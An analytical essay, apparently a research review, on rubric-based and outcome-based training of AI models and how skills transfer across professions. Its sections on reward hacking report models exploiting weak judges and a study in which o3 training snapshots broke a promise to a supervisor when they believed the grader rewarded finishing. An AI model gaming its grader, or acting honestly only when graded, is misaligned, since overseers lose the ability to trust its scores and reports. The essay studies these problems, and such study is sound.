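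Better methods of generating rubrics have helped only a little so far. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics, kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's, then looked for missing criteria and removed misleading ones. When the finished rubrics were used to rank answers from eight models, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.43 with those from expert rubrics. Training on the generated rubrics still raised a model's score on physician-written rubrics by 20.5%, so imperfect rubrics can still be useful. The researchers recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. They work for Handshake AI, which sells expert work to AI developers, but their results support the advice.

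The best result for model-written rubrics comes from finance. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), one model researched the correct figures for each question and a model from another company checked them. Three analysts compared the resulting rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and all three preferred the model's. Some of the expert rubrics contained errors.

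But experts had written the guidance the models followed on evidence, calculations and scoring, and had screened a bank of 200 common tasks. The analysts also worked for the company that developed the system, so they may have favored rubrics that matched its standards. Lee and colleagues didn't use the rubrics for training.

Models can write good rubrics for individual questions if experts provide material such as reference answers or general guidance. Models given only the question are more likely to miss an unstated requirement.

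### Judging better than writing

Rubrics usually rely on a judge at least as capable as the model being trained. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used the model itself as the judge. They first checked that a small Qwen model could recognize better stories than it typically wrote. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and picked a winner. An outside judge preferred these winners to the model's ordinary stories, and the advantage grew with the number of stories the model had to choose from.

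For training, a frozen copy of the model compares eight answers to the same prompt, two at a time, on one criterion. An answer's reward is the fraction of the other seven it beats, so an answer that beats five gets 0.71. After 100 steps, the researchers add another criterion, which counts for half the reward, while the earlier ones share the other half.

They add criteria gradually because a model can overdo any one of them. When they trained a model on a single criterion, such as character development, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

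Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Its win rate against a Qwen model twice the size rose from 12.1% to 40.0%. The method also raised HealthBench scores by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for rubrics tailored to each question.

The human comparison is good evidence that a model can improve its own writing without a better writer to copy. But people still had to define what makes a story good. Motwani and colleagues supplied those criteria by hand, and they built the 13 criteria for health questions from HealthBench's rubrics. J-Zero also depended on other developers' preference data.

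### When scores rise and answers get worse

The strongest evidence against relying on rubrics comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. They separated two problems: a judge may wrongly mark a criterion as met, and a rubric may leave out something important.

To measure the first problem, they trained Qwen models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps they identified the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They then asked three more capable models from different companies to check the same answers. The exploitation rate is

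$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, almost two thirds of the apparent new successes were false. About a third of all the errors involved answers that contained only one of the two things a criterion required. Larger Qwen models exploited the weak judge in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement.

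Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of their reported improvement may come from the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes can't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions, though.

To measure the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and compared its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the three capable judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

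| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include and only 8.6% to checking facts or avoiding faults. Training made the answers about 2.8 times as long. They covered more of the required points but also contained more false claims. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer needs, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead.

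There are reasons not to take the 78.4% at face value. The judges without a rubric were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score conciseness, so they were likely to mark down long answers. The study also used models rather than doctors for this comparison. The training rubrics came from a mostly automated collection, and experts might have written better ones. However, HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are similarly imbalanced, with 76.1% of their weight on things to include.

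The model trained with the stronger judge kept its higher HealthBench score to the end of training, even though its answers had become worse according to judges without a rubric. HealthBench gains in *Rubricon* and *Rubric Curriculum RL* therefore don't show on their own that a model gives better medical advice. To establish that, doctors would need to compare the complete answers.

### Learning what the grader wants

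A model can learn to exploit a rubric through trial and error without knowing that a judge exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models also learn to act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used snapshots from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

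The researchers trained two copies of each model snapshot, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other described them with these preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
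|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. These snapshots aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and the study didn't examine rubric training specifically.

The result is still worrying for rubrics, because a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards may find gaps in a rubric faster than it would by trial and error. It could also be honest only when a rubric rewards honesty, so a high score would be poor evidence of how it acts when nobody is grading it.

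### Whether stronger judges would fix this

The common reply that judges will improve along with the models they grade is largely right about marking errors. The stronger judge in the reward-hacking study made far fewer mistakes, and training with it roughly halved the decline in overall quality. Developers can also train a model specifically to grade. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a smaller model to match the median marks of several leading models, though the smaller model will also learn any mistakes that most of them share.

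A more accurate judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Suppose a rubric for advice on a family trust covers tax rates, deadlines and paperwork, but doesn't mention that the tax authority has started challenging trusts of this kind. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly could give full marks to advice that ignored this risk.

Stronger models might supply the missing criteria themselves. When the three judges in the reward-hacking study worked without the rubric, they noticed problems it didn't cover. A developer could include that kind of overall verdict in the reward, but the evidence for relying on it alone is poor. Judging without a rubric gave the weakest reinforcement-learning result in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, and several judges in *RubricBench* did worse than chance without one. Those were older models, so this may change.

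Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might exploit a rubric and repairs the weaknesses it finds. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the one that answers the questions. In *Rubricon*, deliberately writing bad answers that the rubric might miss improved agreement with experts more than any other step in the first round.

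These methods can find only the faults that some model in the system can recognize. If lawyers know about a tax authority's new approach only from recent disputes with it, no model will add a rubric criterion for that approach until someone describes it to the model. Models will presumably need less of this help as they learn more of what experts know, but finding out how much they still miss requires asking experts.

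### From traces to judgments

Rubrics have reduced the need for expert traces more clearly than the need for expert judgment. In the HealthBench comparison, training on physicians' answers by imitation gave a score of 20.4%, while training on physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, so their judgments were much more useful than their traces.

Rubrics also reduce how much expert judgment developers need. Experts can write general guidance, grade a small sample and leave the rest to a model. Their work then shifts towards finding out what went wrong. In the training system that *APTER* (2026) describes, experts examine cases where they disagree with the model judge and decide whether the answer was bad, the judge made a mistake, the question's rubric was faulty or the general criteria need changing. This work is likely to continue as long as training keeps producing new kinds of mistakes.

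Experts won't always agree on the correction. The analysts who compared finance rubrics disagreed about whether to give points for intermediate steps, and Lee and colleagues point out that financial institutions have different rules on evidence and risk. A developer would have to choose whose rules a rubric follows.

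## Whether skill from verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

Writing rubrics for legal drafting takes lawyers' time, and a developer could save much of it if training on mathematics and programming also made a model better at drafting. Such transfer is plausible because checking each step and abandoning a bad approach help with contracts as well as proofs. People who expect it predict that a model trained only on checkable problems will also improve at open-ended work, perhaps after a delay, and that lawyers' examples and grades will add little. People who doubt it, including those who see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task, predict that most of the gains will stay in fields with a verifier.

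A new model that drafts better contracts than the last one doesn't settle this, because it may have improved for other reasons:

| Other reason | How it could improve legal drafting | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| More human text | The new base model has trained on more contracts and court decisions | Start both models from the same base model |
| Expert data in later training | Lawyers wrote examples or graded drafts | Control everything in the later training |
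| Longer thinking at the time of use | The model checks and redrafts its work before answering | Give both models the same amount of thinking |

Longer thinking is the hardest of these to classify, because training on mathematics often teaches a model to think for longer. But if the model from before that training would draft just as well when given the same extra time, the training hasn't improved its drafting skill.

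### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on a single set of mathematics questions. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Two others imitated correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, one with long reasoning and the other without. All three had the same starting point and trained only on mathematics, so neither extra text nor hidden legal data can explain the differences between them. Each figure below is the average accuracy on four tests:

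| Tests | Base model | Imitating long reasoning | Imitating short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 32.3% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 29.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

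Reinforcement learning improved results in all three groups of tests, while imitation made the model much worse at the non-reasoning ones. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 published models, though those models also differed in many ways besides their training method. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mostly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task.

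This is a good explanation of why reinforcement learning did so little damage, but it is less clear whether it added skill outside mathematics. About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The models trained by imitation gained slightly more on that test, and the base model's score was so low that it may have been giving its answers in the wrong form. The improvement in programming, from 29.7% to 40.6%, is better evidence of added skill, because the models trained by imitation got worse at programming.

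To compare models, the researchers use a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the base model's score, so the index gives very heavy weight to tests on which the base model did badly. For reinforcement learning, the index on non-reasoning tests is 29.3. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from CoQA, a test of short questions about a passage, on which the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The index can also be high because a model learned little mathematics. The copy that imitated short solutions has the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5, mainly because its gain in mathematics was so small.

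IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, is probably the non-reasoning test most like a client's request. The model's score on it rose only slightly, from 69.2% to 70.0%. All of these tests have short answers or simple automatic checks, so the study provides little evidence about whether training on mathematics helps a model write a good legal opinion.

### Varying the questions and the reward separately

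A 2026 experiment comes closer to open-ended work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 questions at a time, using the same algorithm throughout. They varied where the questions came from and what supplied the reward, which was either a verifier or a reward model trained on people's preferences. They then measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to open-ended requests:

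| Training questions | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many fields, mostly science | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many fields, mostly science | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

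Training on mathematics with a verifier improved open-ended answers, but less than chat training did. Its gain was about 45% as large on AlpacaEval and about 71% as large on Arena-Hard. More verifiable questions didn't close the gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

The base model also started with a very low score. It hadn't learned to answer requests, so almost any training that got it to finish a clear answer might have helped. DeepSeek found a similar gap at a much larger scale. R1-Zero was far weaker at open-ended requests than R1, whose training included helpfulness rewards.

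Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger than the reverse. The model trained on chat was never graded against correct answers, yet it almost matched the model trained on mathematics on MATH-500. It did worse only on the hardest contest problems, scoring 11.7% on the AIME compared with 14.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognize correct reasoning. Another possibility is that both kinds of training mostly draw out abilities the base model learned from human text.

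The order of training also mattered. Further training the chat model on mathematics lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its Arena-Hard score held up. A developer who trains a model to draft letters and then trains it on mathematics may have to retrain it on letters.

The study controls well for the three alternative explanations. Every run started from the same base model with known data, and the models answered without a separate thinking phase, under a fixed length limit. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. But the reward model and both judges are language models and may share preferences that a lawyer wouldn't. The main results also held for an 8-billion-parameter model, though this is still far smaller than a commercial model.

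People's preferences added something that verifiable rewards didn't, which is useful evidence for the wider dispute. Those preferences concerned ordinary conversation, so they needn't have come from experts. Judging tax advice would presumably require more knowledge.

### Frontier models on tasks that are hard to score

The largest models may transfer skills better than small ones, and several attempts to measure their performance on open-ended work appeared in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original tests, the time horizons of the best models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those tests with much longer tasks.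 It found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

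But the designs were improving. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one its researchers would want to run.

These results show progress on both kinds of task, but not whether the gap between them is growing, because one result is a doubling time and the other is a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming benchmarks, and it warns that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have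 sped up as much.

### Choosing experiments

The most impressive result in favor of transfer concerns research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the experimental part of this ability by giving models eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments.

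They also recruited 24 experts from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The benchmark compares each model with the best expert attempt on each problem:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor hours the expert needed}}{\text{processor hours the model needed}}$$

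The multiplier is the time an expert took to reach a score divided by the time a model took to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The best models' multipliers had doubled every three months since December 2025.

Final scores improved more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no acceleration. Recent models' speed at reaching an expert's result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to exceed it.

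TasteVal is open-ended in that the models decided which experiments to run, but a program scored each submission, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to verify with quick feedback. A tax lawyer would also learn quickly if a program could report, within hours, how each of 20 trust structures would fare in an audit. The benchmark is good evidence that models can plan an investigation well when they can measure success, but it doesn't test whether they can judge work that has no such measure.

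Models look weaker on tests of research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Human researchers would agree with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting, so longer thinking may have helped a lot, but the benchmark has only 92 pairs.

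*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the same broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This measure could penalize a good idea that nobody pursued. Matching human choices was also an imperfect measure of skill in Go, where the network that better predicted professional moves was the weaker player.

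One of the benchmark's creators argued in a LessWrong forum discussion of *TASTE* that models would probably be much stronger in general by now if gains on one hard-to-verify benchmark transferred very well to other tasks. That is a reasonable inference from how uneven current models are, but it concerns transfer between open-ended tasks as much as transfer from mathematics.

### Work graded by practitioners

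For most professions, the most relevant test is whether practitioners would accept the work. OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to test this. Experienced practitioners compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to a 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's test scores, so GDPval can't show how much the newest models have improved.

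Other recent evidence is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch has less reason than OpenAI to flatter the models, but it is a single employer with its own expectations.

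*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% on a benchmark that covers law, finance, biology and other expert fields. The low score alone is weak evidence about transfer, because the benchmark also includes software engineering and chip design, where many results can be checked. Comparing the legal and software scores would be more informative.

AI may already be better than experts at reviewing research papers. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 preferred feedback written by Claude to reports by paid experts. A model's preference for another model's writing is weak evidence, but former journal editors also favored the AI feedback. So models don't necessarily do badly on open-ended tasks.

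Models also seem to do worse in everyday work than on benchmarks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more verifiable tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark trends imply task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's, at an 80% success rate. The lack of a verifier is one possible cause, but an employee's request may also depend on conversations and habits missing from the model's input, which would be a problem even for a model with perfect legal judgment.

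### Isolating transfer

A model could draft contracts as well as a senior lawyer without having gained that skill from training on mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Developers also spend hundreds of millions of dollars on expert work, and they don't publish which skills they paid experts to teach. If GPT-6 Astra's legal drafting improved, the model may have learned from examples that lawyers wrote.

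Outside evaluators can't easily fill this gap. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove information that could help other developers. A full account of what goes into a model's training would probably be just as sensitive.

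A laboratory could test internally whether skill carries over by training two copies of one large base model, one on mathematics and code alone and the other on the same problems plus lawyers' examples and grades. Both copies would draft the same documents with the same thinking time, and lawyers would compare the drafts without knowing which copy wrote them. If the lawyers had no preference, the expert data would have added little.

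This test would still need experts, since nobody else can say which draft is better, and the experts might disagree. *TASTE* got consistent answers only after having its experts discuss their disagreements and then keeping only the judgments they felt strongly about. But measuring a skill takes far less expert time than teaching it through millions of graded attempts. If three lawyers each compared 200 pairs of drafts, at 15 minutes a pair and $400 an hour, the grading would cost $60,000, probably a tiny fraction of the cost of training the second copy.

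## Which professions can be learned from outcomes

Training on mathematics seems to help only partly with work like legal drafting, so it matters a lot whether a model can learn a profession from that profession's own outcomes. It helps to sort professions by how much effort it takes to check an outcome, how long the outcome takes to arrive, and whether competent people agree on the verdict. The five properties in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* overlap with these criteria, but outcomes can also be missing or misleading, which is common in medicine and law.

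### How people learn from experience

Human experts face the same problem. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when to trust a professional's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment. To their surprise, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues about what will happen, and the person needs long practice with "feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal".

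Confidence in a judgment is no substitute for checking it against outcomes. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He remained sure of his impressions even after the training school's statistics showed that they predicted almost nothing.

In a 1992 review cited by Kahneman and Klein, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants. He found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly. Collins notes in *Expertise* that recruiters typically don't see how their choices turn out, and that judges get no rapid feedback on parole decisions.

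The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a kind environment, that of a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether it rained. Hogarth's example of a wicked one is an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients. A model trained on that ward's records would have learned that his predictions were accurate.

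Machines can learn from thousands of practitioners' outcomes at once, which gives them a big advantage over people. A recruiter may never hear how a rejected candidate's career went, but a large employer could at least record how everyone it hired performed. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinical judgment with statistical or mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, since a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. So machines may learn well even in a field where people learn badly.

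Easily checked outcomes don't guarantee that a profession can be learned from them. Share prices are free to look up, available every day and undisputed. But if public information reliably predicted them, traders would already have acted on it. Kahneman and Klein therefore treat the results of stock picking as close to unpredictable, and a model with perfect feedback may still learn very little.

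### Ten occupations

The table gives rough estimates for a central task in each job:

| Occupation | Cost of checking an outcome | Delay | Do competent people agree? | Expert input still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Cents, once tests exist | Seconds to hours | Mostly, though less about design | Specifications and tests |
| Mathematician | Cents to dollars for a formal proof | Seconds to hours | Yes on correctness, less on importance | Definitions and choice of questions |
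| Protein engineer | About $100 for a binding test | Weeks, or years for a drug | Yes on binding, less on usefulness | Choice of test, controls, spotting artifacts |
| Driver | Very little per mile, but serious crashes are rare | Seconds | Mostly, though fault can be disputed | Deciding which behavior counts as unsafe |
| Forecaster | Almost nothing | Days to decades | Yes, if the question is precise | Writing questions and rules for settling them |
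| Radiologist | Hundreds of dollars or more for a biopsy or follow-up scan | Days to years | Mostly | Labels where no follow-up exists |
| Intensive-care doctor | Little to record survival, millions for a trial | Weeks to months | Yes on survival, less on quality of life | Knowledge of why doctors chose each treatment |
| Teacher | A few dollars for a test, far more to follow pupils into adulthood | Weeks to decades | Partly | Deciding what pupils should learn |
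| Judge | Little to look up a new arrest, but some outcomes never occur | Months to years | Not on what is just | Principles, and the weight given to each harm |
| Novelist | Little for sales figures, hours for a careful reading | Months to decades | Often not | Readers' and editors' judgments |

Money can cover an expensive check, and patience or a good shortcut can deal with a slow one, but none of these resolves a disagreement about what counts as good. It therefore helps to ask separately whether people agree on what counts as good. The four zones that Catalini and colleagues drew, for example, don't distinguish an expensive check from one whose result people would dispute.

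### Tasks within a job

Most jobs belong in more than one row. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in professional life. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The same division helps with machines:

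| Job | A task with usable outcomes | A task that still needs a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Tax lawyer | Predicting whether the tax authority will challenge a deduction | Deciding how much risk a family should take |
| Radiologist | Finding tumors that a biopsy later confirms | Deciding whether a tiny, probably harmless finding justifies more tests |
| Teacher | Choosing exercises that reduce mistakes with fractions | Deciding how much of the week to spend on art |
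| Judge | Predicting whether a defendant will return to court | Deciding how many people to jail to prevent one missed hearing |

A model trained on outcomes can therefore take over a large share of a profession's routine judgments without eliminating the need for experts. But the remaining tasks may support fewer jobs.

### Rare events on the road

A driving program easily gets immediate feedback on most of what it does, but deaths are so rare that it gets little feedback about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

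If the chance of a death in any one mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $F$, the cars need to drive far enough without a death to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The blog Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the figure to 291 million miles.

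Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it had almost reached the first threshold. But the rule of three applies only if nobody has died. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. Each death raises the distance required, even if the driverless car wasn't at fault:

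| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Even if that were the only death, cars with the average American death rate would have at most one death over 271.3 million miles about one time in five. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets in five metropolitan areas. And the calculation assumes that the fleet's driving doesn't change, although Waymo keeps updating its software.

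The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death; at the human rate, they would have had about 58. These are Waymo's own figures, but *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurance-funded research institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million earlier driverless miles. Cars this much better at avoiding serious injuries are probably also better at avoiding deaths.

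Even injury crashes are too rare to train on. Waymo's cars have one about every 1.5 million miles, so developers need more frequent signals, such as near misses and simulated crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

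Somebody still has to choose which outcomes to count. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway it wasn't allowed to use and stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, to match the way police records count vehicles. That is fair for the comparison, but the resulting count would be a bad reward, because a program trained on it would not be penalized for causing crashes between other cars. Understanding AI read the reports on 78 serious crashes and found that Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

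### Outcomes that nobody sees

Court records contain only some of the outcomes needed to learn bail decisions. A judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The records show whether defendants who went home came back to court, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using more than half a million New York City cases. If judges jail people who seem dangerous for reasons missing from the file, such as how they behave in court, the released defendants will be safer than jailed defendants with similar files. A model trained only on released defendants would then underestimate the risk of releasing the others. In 2015, Hogarth and colleagues had similarly described wicked environments as ones where the cases people learn from don't match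 the cases they have to decide.

The researchers got around part of the problem by using the differences between judges. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers can use the model to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and treat the riskiest ten as if they had been jailed. The records show what the remaining 80 did, so the researchers can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If eight of the model's group missed a court date and 11 of the strict judge's group did, the model's selection was better.

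This method can only test policies that are stricter than the most lenient judges. It can't show what would happen to defendants whom every judge jails. For their main estimates, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar files, and then checked how much the results depended on that assumption. They estimated that using the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

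They also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and following its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The judges' departures from their usual patterns mostly added noise. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar, older result in which simple statistical models of 29 clinicians almost always made better diagnoses than the clinicians they imitated. Expert traces can therefore be useful even where experts get poor feedback, because a model can copy their policy without their inconsistency.

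The bail study is good evidence that outcomes can improve a judge's predictions, but it doesn't settle how to use those predictions. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return to court, but a judge may also care about a defendant's job or children.

### Outcomes that mislead

A model can learn the wrong lesson from intensive-care records even though they cover nearly everything, including who died. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained the "AI Clinician" on the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours it chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

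The researchers evaluated the AI Clinician on past cases, without using it to treat anyone. They estimated that its choices would have been better on average than the doctors', and found that mortality was lowest when the doses doctors gave happened to match its recommendations.

The difficulty is that doctors give more drugs to sicker patients. Suppose a drug reduces mortality from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. If doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones, the death rates are:

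| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 36 of 90 | 0.8 of 10 | 37% |
| Without the drug | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 14% |

Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients. The drug saves lives among both the sicker and the healthier patients, but patients who receive it die more than twice as often overall as those who don't. A model can correct for this if the records show how sick each patient was, but not if the doctors reacted to something that nobody wrote down.

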